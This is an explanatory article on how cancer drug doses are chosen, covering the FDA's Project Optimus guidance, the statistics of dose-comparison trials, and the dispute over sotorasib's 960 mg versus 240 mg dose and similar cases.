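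A more modest estimate, which assumes much less, comes from researchers who simulated what the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former US soldiers, would save on drugs like pembrolizumab if it dosed by body weight and shared opened vials between patients. University of Michigan's *Changing the way immune-based cancer drugs are delivered could reduce costs* puts the saving at 14%, and Healio's *Weight-based dosing strategy could sharply reduce spending on U.S. cancer drugs* (2023) puts it at $74 million out of about $537 million a year. In 2014, pembrolizumab's own label recommended 2 mg per kilogram, or 140 mg for a 70 kg patient. Merck later switched, with the FDA's approval, to a fixed 200 mg every three weeks, which gives the same patient 43% more.

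Hospitals and doctors gain from higher doses too. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays doctors an extra 6% of a drug's average price for each infusion. A doctor would earn about $720 on a 200 mg dose of pembrolizumab, which ICIJ estimates costs $12,000, and $180 on a 50 mg dose. Hospitals that treat many poor patients can also buy drugs at a steep discount and charge insurers more than they paid.

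These incentives explain why few people went back to test lower doses after approval. They don't explain the 3+3 rule as well, since university teams used it as often as companies did. A company can also lose money from a dose that is too high, because a patient who stops after four months on a full dose buys less of the drug than one who takes half the dose for a year. But at the AACR meeting some participants said changing a dose complicates marketing once the company has set a price, and by the time most phase III results arrive, a company has already built its plans around one dose.

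### What too little drug costs

Underdosing can kill people too, and some of the evidence comes from the same leukaemia drugs. In the first trial of idelalisib, the median time before the disease progressed was 32 months for patients on at least 150 mg twice a day and 7 months for those on lower doses. In the first trial of venetoclax, the share of patients without progression after 15 months was 58% below 400 mg, 69% at 400 mg and 77% above 400 mg. The investigators recommended 400 mg after weighing response against safety. Neither trial assigned doses at random, but the large gap for idelalisib shows that a targeted drug can stop working if the dose is too low.

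Missed doses may do harm as well. In one study of 315 patients on ibrutinib in the UK and Ireland, 68.5% of those who stopped taking it for more than 14 days in the first year survived that year, against 83.8% of the whole group. Sicker patients are more likely to miss doses, which could account for much of the gap. Ibrutinib's side effects often made patients stop, and if a high dose was the cause, this result supports using a lower one.

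The usual dose of some treatments may already be too low. Frank Lin of the National Cancer Institute told the AACR meeting that this might be true of radionuclides, drugs that carry radiation to the tumour. Doctors set the dose limits for these drugs by extrapolating from external radiotherapy, and patients seldom have DLTs.

Campaigners for lower doses can overstate their case. In The Cancer Letter's *When "safe and effective" is not "reasonable and necessary"*, the oncologist Mark Ratain, who co-wrote the $31 billion study, and the law professor David Hyman say randomized trials have proven that the approved doses of abiraterone, sotorasib, ribociclib and nivolumab are excessive. *Clinical research in oncology* describes a trial of abiraterone, a prostate cancer drug, in which a quarter of the dose, taken with food, did about as well as the full dose. But the trial had only 72 men and relied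 on an early sign of benefit, which is too little to prove that men on the lower dose live as long.

The Cancer Letter's *Optimizing dosing of expensive and toxic oncology drugs* (2025) calculates that Medicare would save $1.84 billion a year if it paid for only 40 mg of nivolumab every four weeks instead of 480 mg. Doctors in India have reported that patients lived longer on similarly low doses than on older chemotherapy, but KFF Health News notes that they never compared low doses with the standard dose. Bristol Myers Squibb, which makes nivolumab, says the evidence suggests that lower doses or shorter treatment harmed patients.

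Settling such a dispute takes a very large trial. If a drug shrinks tumours in 40% of patients, researchers need about 750 patients to be reasonably sure that a lower dose is no more than ten percentage points worse, and about 3,000 to rule out a loss of five points. The studies the FDA requires are much smaller. For futibatinib, a bile duct cancer drug approved in 2022, it asked for a comparison of 16 mg and 20 mg in at least 120 patients. With 60 patients at each dose and a response rate of about 42%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points either way. A study of that size can show that the lower dose causes far fewer side effects, but it could easily miss a loss of benefit that most patients would care about.

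## What Project Optimus asks for and what the FDA can enforce

When the FDA orders a dose study at approval, doctors have usually been prescribing the drug for years by the time the company finishes the study. The FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence, which coordinates the agency's work on cancer treatments, began Project Optimus in 2021 to try to move that work before approval. On its *Project Optimus* web page, the agency says it wants companies to look for doses that maximize safety and tolerability as well as efficacy, and to randomize patients among several doses as early in development as they can.

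### How the initiative began

In October 2021, four FDA officials made the public case for Project Optimus in *The Drug-Dosing Conundrum in Oncology*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine. Richard Pazdur, an oncologist, had led the agency's regulation of cancer drugs since 1999, and Marc Theoret was his deputy at the centre. Mirat Shah, also an oncologist, and Atiqur Rahman, who directs a division of clinical pharmacologists, lead the project.

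Precision Oncology News' *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era* summarizes the officials' argument. Companies in a hurry tended to take a high dose into their main trials to give the drug its best chance of showing a benefit. The officials wanted them to weigh all the early evidence on blood levels, benefit and safety instead of automatically choosing the MTD. They pointed to pembrolizumab and nivolumab, whose makers tried a wide range of doses and chose ones below the MTD.

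Pembrolizumab is a weaker example than it looks. Merck randomized patients to either 2 or 10 mg per kilogram and chose the lower dose. But Mark Ratain and colleagues objected in 2022 that nobody had randomized patients to less than 2 mg per kilogram every three weeks. Merck had good evidence that 10 mg per kilogram was more than patients needed, but no such evidence on whether 2 was also more than they needed.

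Patients had also been pressing for a change. Anne Loeser, who had metastatic breast cancer, and others set up the Patient-Centered Dosing Initiative, which LBBC's *A new era in dosing* dates to 2019. MBC Alliance's *The Patient-Centered Dosing Initiative* reports the group's survey of 1,221 people with metastatic breast cancer, 86% of whom had had at least one bad side effect from their cancer drug. Of those patients, one in five had gone to hospital because of it, and more than two in five had missed at least one treatment. The survey could not show whether lower doses would have controlled the cancer equally well.

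Accounts differ on what started the project. Precision Oncology News links it to the FDA's interest in the survey after Loeser's group presented it at the June 2021 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. But Citeline's *US FDA's 'Project Optimus' Will Encourage Move Away From Conventional Dose-Finding* reports that Shah had already mentioned the project by name at another conference on 20 May, though the FDA may have heard from the patients before June. KFF Health News says Pazdur launched the project at Ratain's urging.

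None of the ideas were new. Friends of Cancer Research proposed randomized comparisons of doses in phase II in 2013. Ratain blames the FDA for the delay, because its cancer reviewers "basically gave oncology a pass" on the 1994 international dosing guideline. Pazdur more or less admitted this when he announced the project. According to AgencyIQ's *Comments on FDA dose optimization guidance showcase gap*, he said the agency was asking for nothing more than it asked for with drugs for other diseases.

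### What the guidance asks companies to do

The FDA issued draft guidance in January 2023 and the final version in August 2024. Clinical Leader's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Dose Optimization for Oncology Therapies* says the final text "largely resembles" the draft, apart from a few noteworthy differences. The firmest demands were already in the draft. Pink Sheet's *No Excuses* reports that the FDA emphasized randomized comparisons there and refused to accept a drug's place in a fast-track programme as a reason to skip the dose work. Eglovitch (2024), *FDA finalizes guidance on dose optimization studies for cancer drugs*, reports that when the final version came out, the agency stressed that no single approach suits every drug.

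The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) defines an optimized dosage as one that strikes the best balance of benefit and risk, or achieves the intended effect with as little toxicity as possible. Dosage includes the schedule, so 200 mg every three weeks and 200 mg every six weeks are different dosages. The advice does not cover the first dose to try in people. It also does not specifically cover cell and gene therapies, cancer vaccines or the radiation-carrying drugs whose usual dose may already be too low, though the FDA says parts of it may apply to them.

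The FDA asks for every protocol to include a plan for measuring the drug in patients' blood. In dose-finding trials, the measurements should be taken after both the first dose and repeated doses. Two people who swallow the same pill can have quite different blood levels, so these measurements let a company relate benefit and side effects to the amount of drug that reached the blood. The FDA also wants companies to test early how food affects the absorption of a pill, the issue behind ceritinib's change of dose three years after approval.

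While a trial is still escalating, the company can add patients at lower doses that have already proved tolerable, in groups called backfill cohorts. A 3+3 trial treats three to six patients at each dose, and if none of three patients responds, the true response rate could still be well over 50%. If none of 15 responds, the rate is very unlikely to be above 20%. Backfilling need not slow the trial, because the extra patients can enrol while the investigators wait for results at the next dose up.

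The company should then compare several dosages in a trial that measures tumour shrinkage, safety and tolerability. The FDA recommends randomizing patients to groups that each stay on one dosage. It suggests that companies consider hiding the dosage from patients and doctors, since expecting a higher dose to work better may bias how they judge the results. A company can also test two doses in the large trial meant to win approval and drop the worse one partway through. In that case it must adjust its statistics, because testing two doses against the standard treatment gives an ineffective drug two chances to appear effective.

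The FDA asks for much more information on side effects than a count of DLTs in the first cycle. Companies should report how long patients stayed on the drug, how many received every planned dose, how many had to pause, reduce or stop treatment, and how soon the first dose change came. They should also consider mild effects that persist, such as grade 1 or 2 diarrhoea, when choosing a dose, and the FDA encourages them to ask patients directly about their symptoms. These measures could have exposed the problem with niraparib's 300 mg dose before phase III.

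A company cannot use the difficulty of manufacturing several pill strengths as a reason to skip the dose comparison. It also cannot assume that a dose chosen for one cancer suits another cancer or a combination with another drug. It has to justify the dose for each new use and do more dose-finding if its data fall short.

### What a randomized dose comparison can show

In an ordinary phase I trial, patients at the low doses enrol first and patients at the high doses months later. The two groups may differ in their cancers, health or earlier treatment, any of which could explain a difference in results. Randomly assigning patients to doses removes this problem, but chance can still produce large differences between small groups.

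Suppose a company randomizes 80 patients, 40 to 100 mg a day and 40 to 200 mg. It gets these results:

| Result | 100 mg | 200 mg | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank | 16 of 40 (40%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 5 points | −17 to +27 points |
| Needed a lower dose because of side effects | 8 of 40 (20%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 25 points | +5 to +45 points |

The usual approximate interval for the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, with 40 patients in each group, is

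(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/40 + p₂(1 − p₂)/40]

For tumour shrinkage this gives 0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.0060 + 0.0062), or 0.05 ± 0.22.

The company can be fairly confident that 200 mg is harder to tolerate, but it knows very little about which dose works better. The higher dose could help anywhere from 17 fewer to 27 more patients in every hundred. Halving the width of that range would take four times as many patients.

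Trials of this size often miss a real difference between doses or show one that doesn't exist. If 200 mg really shrinks tumours in 45% of patients and 100 mg in only 30%, about one trial in five would still show a gap of two patients or fewer, and the company might well conclude that the doses were equivalent. If both doses work in 40% of patients, about one trial in five would show the higher dose ahead by four patients or more.

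The FDA accepts this. The trial should be large enough to assess safety and activity at each dosage, but the company does not have to prove that one dose is better than another, or no worse, to the standard of a final trial. Shah, Rahman and Theoret, writing with Ratain, Loeser and employees of Merck and Pfizer in a Friends of Cancer Research white paper, describe the aim as understanding the general shape of the relation between dose, benefit and harm. Other evidence has to help settle the choice of dose. For example, if 200 mg produces barely higher blood levels than 100 mg, a large loss of benefit at 100 mg is hard to believe, even if a trial with 40 patients per group appears to show one.

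The white paper's decision rule is to take the higher dose if it shows a clear extra benefit with acceptable safety, and the lower one if the two look alike. With 40 patients per dose, two doses can look alike even when the higher one works considerably better, so this rule will sometimes give up real benefit. A company that defaults to the higher dose will sometimes give patients extra side effects without extra benefit. Statistics alone can't determine which mistake is worse, because that depends on the disease and on whether a patient who does badly on the low dose can move up in time. The white paper suggests allowing patients to move up during the trial.

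A comparison also ranks only the doses the company tested, which is the problem with pembrolizumab's 2 and 10 mg per kilogram. If the benefit has already levelled off at both doses, the lower one ranks first but may still be several times too high. Lesley Seymour of the Canadian Cancer Trials Group told Precision Oncology News that testing too narrow a range, or too few doses, can miss the lowest effective dose. The white paper recommends spacing doses two to three times apart, so that drug levels in patients' blood do not overlap, and setting the lowest at the smallest dose the company expects to work.

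Time is also a problem, because tumours that respond to a drug shrink within a few months, while late side effects and effects on survival take much longer to appear. If a company keeps following the patients after its next trial begins, the later data can help with the drug's label but come too late to guide the dose in that trial.

Companies are running these comparisons on the FDA's advice, but statisticians and the agency itself are still working out the best method. In September 2025 the agency began a research project on the problem with MD Anderson. Ying Yuan, who had won the FDA's endorsement of BOIN, leads the work there with two colleagues. The project description, FDA's *Statistical Designs and Considerations for Dose Optimization*, states that "it is still unknown how to best determine the optimized dosages" through randomized trials. The problem is harder still for drug combinations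 and for drugs that treat several cancers.

### A new question, with the 3+3 rule still allowed

The old phase I trial was designed to find the highest dose patients could tolerate. Under the guidance, a company has to ask which dose is best, and that can be a different dose. In the earlier example of a drug whose benefit levels off, the highest tolerable dose was dose 3, but most doctors would choose dose 2.

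Some critics define the best dose more strictly than the FDA does. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain, 2026) calls for compelling evidence that a dose is the smallest one capable of the maximum benefit. Read literally, that standard picks dose 3 in the example, because dose 3 shrinks tumours in 40% of patients and dose 2 in 38%. The FDA's definition allows a slightly less effective dose if it is much less harmful. A trial with 40 patients per dose could not detect the two-point difference in tumour shrinkage, and it could easily miss the difference in DLT rates, 12% against 25%.

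In its guidance, the FDA does not object to using the 3+3 rule to raise the dose. It does not mention the rule, the CRM or BOIN. It criticizes trials that treat a few patients at each level for a short time, stop at a set rate of DLTs, and carry the resulting MTD forward. This describes a standard CRM trial as well as a 3+3 trial. The FDA does recommend models, but for choosing which doses to compare after escalation. A company could escalate by the 3+3 rule, backfill two promising doses, randomize patients between them, and still follow the advice completely.

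This changes the stakes of the long argument between statisticians and clinicians. The MTD used to be the chosen dose, and now it is the top of the range for the next trial. An escalation that goes too high does less damage than before, because the randomized comparison includes a lower dose and patients' dose reductions show that the higher one is too much.

An escalation that stopped too low is harder to repair. In the earlier example, the 3+3 rule named dose 2 as the MTD about a third of the time, after rejecting dose 3 as too toxic. The company would then compare dose 2 with dose 1 and would not learn how dose 3 would have done. If the benefit has levelled off at dose 2, stopping there does no harm. If the benefit is still rising, the company takes too weak a dose into its main trial, with a randomized comparison to support it. The 3+3 rule's tendency to stop too low is therefore still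 a reason to prefer a better escalation design, though a narrower one than statisticians had been giving since 1990.

### From advice to refusal

Everything described so far is advice, but the FDA has several ways to press it on a company. The gentlest is a meeting. Companies can discuss their dose plan with the agency before a drug is first given to a person, and an FDA reviewer told Precision Oncology News that more of them were doing so. FDA slides by Shord (2023) list one kind of meeting that the agency grants within 14 days of a request and holds within 50, and a separate programme of paired meetings for companies that use models. A company can ignore what it hears, but it will have learned early, from the people who will review its drug, what they think is wrong with the plan.

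The guidance makes the same advice public, so small companies and investors can read it. Like other FDA guidance, it has no legal force, but a company has to explain any departure from it and can cite it to support choices that follow it.

A clinical hold, an order that a trial may not start or continue, is the first FDA power that can stop a company. In the guidance, the FDA warns that it may impose a hold if a company picks a dose without adequate justification. It gives three possible grounds: patients face an unreasonable and significant risk, there is too little information to judge the risk, or the trial's design cannot meet its own objectives. Under federal regulations, the last ground applies only to phase II and III trials, so it is of little use against a weak phase I design. It is more useful when a company wants to start its main trial on a dose it has barely studied. A hold uses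 up time on the company's patent, so the threat can work without the FDA imposing holds often.

The FDA can also attach postmarketing requirements to an approval. In 2021, it approved the lung cancer drug sotorasib but ordered a comparison of the approved dose with a quarter of it. Such studies have had long delays and led to few label changes, and patients take the original dose in the meantime. The FDA has less power once a drug is on sale. A spokesperson for the US health department told KFF Health News in 2026 that the agency usually can't compel dose-ranging studies after approval. That fits with the sotorasib order, which the FDA imposed at the moment of approval, when the company still needed the agency's permission to sell the drug. After approval, the law generally requires new safety information before the FDA can demand another study, so suspecting that half the dose would work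 as well isn't enough.

Refusing approval is the FDA's strongest power and the hardest to use. By law, a drug must be safe and effective for the use on its label, and a drug that clearly beats the older treatment at one dose can meet that standard even if a lower dose would have worked as well. The FDA accepted niraparib at 300 mg for this reason. Refusing such a drug would hurt the patients who need it as well as the company that skipped the dose work. In its guidance, the FDA warns of holds but never says it will refuse a drug because the company did not compare doses.

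So the FDA is best placed to insist on good dose work before the main trial starts, when a hold harms no patient already benefiting from the drug and the company can still change course cheaply. The white paper also appeals to companies' self-interest, arguing that doing this work before approval may spare them holds, extra studies and postmarketing requirements. That argument persuades only companies that expect the FDA to impose such measures.

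### The FDA after Pazdur

That expectation depends on the FDA's reviewers, and many of them have left. More than 3,000 FDA employees lost their jobs in cuts that began in April 2025. That autumn Pazdur moved up from the Oncology Center of Excellence to run the FDA's main drug review centre, and in December he retired after less than a month in the post. BioSpace's *Pazdur declines to announce candidacy for vacated FDA commissioner role* reports that he later said commissioner Marty Makary had pressed him to support accepting one pivotal trial for approval instead of two.

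Angelo de Claro, who had been at the FDA for 15 years, now directs the oncology centre. The centre's 2025 annual report still lists Shah and Rahman among the leaders of Project Optimus and says the project advises review teams in every cancer division, from before the first human trial until the company applies for approval. De Claro's opening message covers faster reviews, artificial intelligence and international cooperation, but doesn't mention dosing. This is weak evidence of his priorities, since the project has its own entry a few pages later.

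Turnover has continued above him. Makary resigned in May 2026. In December, The Cancer Letter's *Sara Brenner named FDA acting commissioner, Jeff Vacirca named deputy commissioner* (2026) reported that Brenner had replaced Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner and that Vacirca, a community oncologist in New York, would be deputy commissioner for drugs.

The agency's new leaders have talked mostly about speed. In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot programme to get drugs into first human trials sooner, partly by settling problems with an application before they lead to a hold. Faster starts need not conflict with careful dosing, because most of the dose work comes later. But unlike a regulation, which would bind companies whoever ran the agency, non-binding guidance works only as long as reviewers keep raising it in meetings and their superiors back them when a company complains about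 the delay.

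## Sotorasib and the drugs that followed it

Amgen had already chosen the dose of its lung cancer drug sotorasib when the FDA began Project Optimus, so the case became a test of whether the agency could correct a dose late. Sotorasib, sold as Lumakras, blocks KRAS G12C, a mutated form of the protein KRAS that occurs in about 13% of lung adenocarcinomas. For decades researchers had failed to make a drug against KRAS because its smooth surface has few places for a drug to bind. The mutated form has a small pocket where a drug can bind and lock the protein in its inactive state. Before sotorasib, patients whose cancer had progressed after a first treatment usually got docetaxel, an older chemotherapy that shrank tumours in about 12% of them.

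### How Amgen arrived at 960 mg

The first trial of sotorasib, CodeBreaK 100, began in August 2018, with planned daily doses of 180, 360, 720 and 960 mg. According to the review *Drugging KRAS*, no patient had a dose-limiting toxicity at any of these doses, and Amgen took 960 mg into phase II.

The sotorasib trial never found a maximum tolerated dose. The approved dose, 960 mg, was the highest one tested, although Healio's *Improving dose optimization in oncology* (2021) says it was based on the maximum tolerated dose.

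The results gave little reason to prefer the top dose. *Selective KRAS G12C inhibitors in non-small cell lung cancer*, another review, reports that tumours shrank at every dose. Of 59 lung cancer patients, 19 responded, including 12 of the 34 who took 960 mg (35%). That leaves 7 responders among the 25 patients on lower doses (28%). Chance could easily produce a gap this large in such small groups.

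Patients on 960 mg had about the same amount of drug in their blood as patients on 180 mg, because the gut can absorb only a limited amount of sotorasib at once. Pharmacy Times' *Project Optimus and Its Impact on the Oncology Treatment Landscape* (2025) quotes the FDA's reviewers, who did not consider 960 mg "to be optimized". It also reports that patients with the highest blood levels did worse than those with lower ones. Very ill patients may clear the drug more slowly, so this doesn't prove that more drug does harm, but it doesn't support a high dose either. The 960 mg dose also required patients to swallow eight 120 mg tablets a day.

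### What the FDA required in 2021

In January 2021, Ratain and Lichter, in *Empowering the FDA to Require Dose Optimization of All New Oncology Drugs*, urged the FDA to make Amgen optimize sotorasib's dose as a condition of approval. Amgen announced a comparison of doses in April. On 28 May the FDA granted accelerated approval, a conditional form that relies on early signs of benefit. The approval was based on a trial with no comparison group, in which tumours shrank in 36% of patients.

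The FDA (2023) later set out the two postmarketing requirements it attached:

- a randomized trial to confirm that sotorasib helps patients, judged by progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies);
- a randomized trial to compare the safety and efficacy of 960 mg with those of a lower daily dose.

The FDA justified the dose comparison on safety grounds, saying that side-effect reports from ordinary use would not be enough to assess a known risk of gut toxicity. That reason probably gave the order a firmer legal basis than a wish to find the smallest effective dose would have. The Cancer Letter's *What's the right dose of sotorasib?* (2023) gives the deadlines as October 2022 for completing the trial and February 2023 for the final report.

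By then it was too late to change the dose in the confirmatory trial. The last patient had enrolled on 26 April 2021, a month before the approval, and everyone in the sotorasib group was assigned 960 mg. In June 2021 Pazdur said it was "very, very difficult to retrofit a lower dose" after the usual study, according to The Cancer Letter's *RIP MTD*.

### The comparison of 960 mg with 240 mg

Investigators randomly assigned 209 patients with previously treated lung cancer to 960 or 240 mg of sotorasib once a day. Patients and doctors knew the dose. Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues presented the results in *Sotorasib 960 mg versus 240 mg in pretreated KRAS G12C advanced NSCLC* (2023), and the full paper followed in 2024.

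| Result | 960 mg (104 patients) | 240 mg (105 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median progression-free survival | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median overall survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Grade 3 or worse side effects attributed to the drug | 35.6% | 19.2% |
| Diarrhoea attributed to the drug | 35.6% | 21.2% |
| Paused or reduced the drug because of side effects | 39.4% | 22.1% |
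| Stopped the drug because of side effects | 12.5% | 9.6% |

The side-effect rows leave out one patient in the 240 mg group.

Out of every 100 patients, the higher dose shrank tumours in about 8 more and caused severe side effects in about 16 more. The 95% confidence intervals run from 4 fewer to 20 more for tumour responses, and from 4 to 28 more for severe side effects. So the trial shows that 960 mg causes more severe side effects, but not whether it works better.

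The doctors who decided which side effects to blame on the drug knew each patient's dose, and this may have widened the gap. In the full paper, *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily*, Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues also count diarrhoea from any cause. It affected 39.4% of patients on the higher dose and 31.7% on the lower one, a difference of about eight points, compared with 14 for diarrhoea blamed on the drug.

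Raising the dose of sotorasib from 240 mg to 960 mg increased the total exposure over a day and the peak level in the blood by a factor of only 1.3 each. Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain have called the exposures at the two doses identical, which is a slight overstatement. If the body clears the drug equally fast at both doses, even patients who absorbed all of a 240 mg dose would absorb only about 310 mg of a 960 mg dose. At least two-thirds of the larger dose would therefore never reach the bloodstream.

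Most of the argument since then has been about survival. The death rate at any given time was 25% lower for patients on 960 mg than for patients on 240 mg. Healio's *Higher sotorasib dose reduces risk for death in KRAS-mutant lung cancer* (2023) presents this in its headline as an established effect, but the confidence interval runs from a 47% lower rate to a 7% higher one. If the two doses were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one trial in nine.

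The width of the confidence interval implies that about 125 patients had died. Researchers would need about 380 deaths, roughly three times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 25% reduction in the death rate. The investigators had not designed the trial to test the difference formally. In their 2023 summary they wrote that the higher dose had "improved" survival, and in the full paper they called survival longer "in this descriptive analysis".

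The other evidence is mixed. Progression-free survival was almost the same at both doses, and a higher dose that doesn't further delay the cancer's growth has few ways to prolong life. But the response rate and overall survival were both somewhat better at 960 mg, as were the results of a trial in colorectal cancer. That trial gave 160 patients either a standard treatment or the drug panitumumab plus one of the two doses of sotorasib. Compared with the standard treatment, the rate of progression or death was 51% lower at 960 mg and 42% lower at 240 mg. However, the trial was not designed to compare the two doses, and with about 50 patients in each group, the nine-point gap is weak evidence that the higher dose works better.

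A meta-analysis led by Aung combined ten lung cancer studies. Tumours shrank in 33% of the 1,347 patients who started at 960 mg and in 26% of the 130 who started lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that lower doses may work about as well, but their data are too thin to support this, because 105 of the 130 patients on lower doses probably came from the randomized trial. The higher dose also looked better on progression-free survival in the pooled data than in the randomized trial alone, probably because doctors outside randomized trials start frailer patients on lower doses.

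### Why the label stayed at 960 mg

The FDA had to decide on the dose while the evidence for the drug itself was in doubt. The confirmatory trial assigned 345 patients to sotorasib or docetaxel, but 23 of the 174 in the docetaxel group never took any treatment, compared with 2 of the 171 in the sotorasib group. Sotorasib delayed progression by a median of five weeks, but patients had scans only every six weeks, and one FDA reanalysis cut the difference to about five days. Patients on sotorasib did not live longer than those on docetaxel. In October 2023, the FDA's outside advisers voted 10 to 2 that nobody could reliably interpret the main result.

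That December the FDA refused full approval and asked for a new confirmatory trial. *FDA Issues CRL for Sotorasib in Advanced/Metastatic KRAS G12C+ NSCLC* (Conroy, 2024) reports that the agency also considered the dose-comparison requirement met. The approved dose remained 960 mg. This account comes from an Amgen press release, and the FDA did not publish its decision letter at the time.

FDA officials gave some of their reasoning in *The Retrofit*, a commentary by Singh, Vellanki and Pazdur in the Journal of Clinical Oncology. Ratain (2025), in *Reducing Drug Toxicity and Costs Through Off-Label Dosing*, says they noted that patients on the higher dose lived longer, though the difference was not statistically significant. For patients with a fatal cancer, a possible extra month of life can matter more than a higher risk of diarrhoea. Patients who couldn't tolerate the dose could also take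 less, and doctors in the trial reduced doses only in the 960 mg group. Amgen's *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results* relies on the same survival figures, along with the response rate and the colorectal trial.

Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain, in *Sotorasib, the Poster Child for Project Optimus*, answer that the trial found no significant gain on any measure of benefit, so the extra toxicity has no justification. They also argue that a higher dose cannot work better if the body cannot absorb the extra drug. They suggest that if Amgen believes patients need more drug in the blood, it should test 120 to 240 mg twice a day against 240 mg once a day. Splitting the dose would get around the limit on absorption, so it would test whether more drug helps much better than giving 960 mg at once.

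Defenders of the 960 mg dose want proof that 240 mg works as well, while critics want proof that 960 mg works better. A trial with about 100 patients per dose was too small to show either, so 960 mg stayed on the label. On the evidence so far, the critics have the stronger case, because the blood levels give a reason to expect little difference in benefit and the side effects differ clearly. Tumours also shrank in 25% of patients on the low dose, and even the bottom of the confidence interval, 17%, is above docetaxel's 12%. But the survival figures leave room for doubt, and a doctor could reasonably choose the higher dose for a fit patient.

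Both sides have competing interests. Amgen paid for the trial. All three critics are directors of a non-profit, the Optimal Cancer Care Alliance, and Ratain has testified for generic drug makers in patent cases.

The FDA could have threatened to withdraw the drug, since its approval was still conditional. Strohbehn and colleagues think the agency probably considered and rejected this, and that it may have lacked the power to order a new dose while leaving the drug on sale. KFF Health News' *Amgen Plows Ahead With Costly, Highly Toxic Cancer Dosing Despite FDA Challenge* says the FDA could in principle demand a different dose before it grants full approval, perhaps in 2028.

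Amgen had little financial reason to lower the dose. The drug cost more than $20,000 a month at 960 mg, and each patient who switched to 240 mg would cut the company's revenue by about $180,000 a year. KFF also reports that Amgen had filed a provisional patent application on the 240 mg dose before the approval. The company declined to discuss the patent or the price. Ratain asked Medicare to pay for only 240 mg a day, but a Medicare spokesperson said the program would do so only if the FDA changed the approved dose. Some doctors lowered the dose anyway, including lung cancer specialists at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, who start patients on a lower dose.

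### Divarasib and elisrasib

Two newer drugs, divarasib and elisrasib, block the same mutated protein. In September 2026, Strohbehn and colleagues described an announcement that patients on divarasib had lived longer, and gone longer without their cancer progressing, than patients on sotorasib or adagrasib, the other first-generation drug. The full results had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The three critics expect divarasib to become the preferred drug of its kind if the results hold up, but they don't accept that this would settle the dose, because a drug that beats older ones at 400 mg a day could work as well at 100 mg.

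The first trial of divarasib in lung cancer used doses from 50 to 400 mg a day. Tumours shrank even at 50 mg, but the investigators expanded the trial at 400 mg, and later trials used that dose. The published paper gives blood levels for only four patients, all on 400 mg, and no systematic analysis of how side effects changed with dose. Strohbehn and colleagues reconstructed each patient's result from a published chart and saw no clear relationship between the dose and how often, or how far, tumours shrank. They conclude that the public evidence does not show 400 mg to be the lowest dose with the full effect, though they accept that it may be.

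They are right that the public data do not establish this, but a substantial advantage for 400 mg could also go undetected in groups this small. Blood levels would help, as they did with sotorasib. If the levels kept rising up to 400 mg, a higher dose could in principle do more, and if they levelled off at 100 mg, the case for 400 mg would be weak. The company may have shown the FDA measurements that it has not published.

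Strohbehn and colleagues say the same question applies to elisrasib, and that a better-designed molecule does not resolve it. They acknowledge that both drugs entered human trials before the FDA announced Project Optimus in 2021. But the companies chose the doses for their main trials afterwards, when they knew what the agency wanted, so the critics treat the two drugs as an early test of whether companies have changed their behaviour.

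The survival result makes a correction to divarasib's dose less likely. The FDA would be reluctant to delay a drug that prolongs life. It could order a dose comparison at approval, as it did for sotorasib in 2021, but 960 mg of sotorasib never convincingly beat docetaxel. If 400 mg of divarasib has a proven survival benefit, patients and doctors will have much better grounds for refusing a lower dose.

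### Drugs that reached the market at a lower dose

Amgen took a different course with tarlatamab, an antibody for small-cell lung cancer that brings immune cells into contact with tumour cells. Its phase II trial compared 10 mg with 100 mg, and the lower dose looked better on both benefit and harm. Tumours shrank in 40% of patients on 10 mg and 32% on 100 mg, and the median time to progression or death was 4.9 months against 3.9. An immune reaction called cytokine release syndrome affected 51% of patients on the low dose and 61% on the high dose, and a toxic effect on the nervous system affected 8% and 28%. The FDA approved 10 mg in 2024.

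Choosing a dose of sunvozertinib, a drug for a rare type of lung cancer, was nearly as easy. In the trial that supported its US approval, tumours shrank in 46% of patients at both 200 and 300 mg, but severe diarrhoea affected 2% of patients at 200 mg and 21% at 300 mg. The FDA approved 200 mg. China had approved 300 mg in 2023 based on an earlier trial, so the recommended dose differs between the two countries.

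The closest parallel to sotorasib is trastuzumab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries chemotherapy into cancer cells. In one type of lung cancer, investigators compared doses of 5.4 and 6.4 mg per kilogram without telling patients or doctors which dose each patient received.

| Higher dose compared with lower | Sotorasib, 960 v 240 mg | Trastuzumab deruxtecan, 6.4 v 5.4 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank | 33% v 25% | 56% v 50% |
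| Median progression-free survival | 5.4 v 5.6 months | 12.9 v 10.0 months |
| Median overall survival | 13.0 v 11.7 months | 17.3 v 19.0 months |
| Grade 3 or worse side effects attributed to the drug | 36% v 19% | 60% v 40% |
| Dose on the US label | Higher | Lower |

In both trials the higher dose shrank tumours somewhat more often and caused many more severe side effects, and the small differences in survival could be due to chance. Yet the FDA kept the higher dose of sotorasib and approved the lower dose of trastuzumab deruxtecan. It approved that lower dose in 2022 on earlier results from the same trial, whereas the figures given here come from a final analysis published in 2025. The agency was choosing a first dose of trastuzumab deruxtecan for these patients, but with sotorasib it would have had to replace a dose that doctors were already prescribing. Lung inflammation, which can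 kill, also weighed against the higher dose of trastuzumab deruxtecan, affecting 32% of patients at that dose and 15% at the lower one.

The main trial of iberdomide, a pill for multiple myeloma, included a dose comparison at the FDA's suggestion. Lonial (2026), in *Dr Lonial on the Impact of Project Optimus*, describes a two-stage phase III trial of 800 patients. In the first stage, investigators randomized 279 patients to a standard combination or to iberdomide at 1.0, 1.3 or 1.6 mg with two other drugs. They chose 1 mg, which is below the MTD, for the second stage. The FDA gave the iberdomide combination accelerated approval in August 2026 because it left more patients with no cancer cells that a sensitive test could find.

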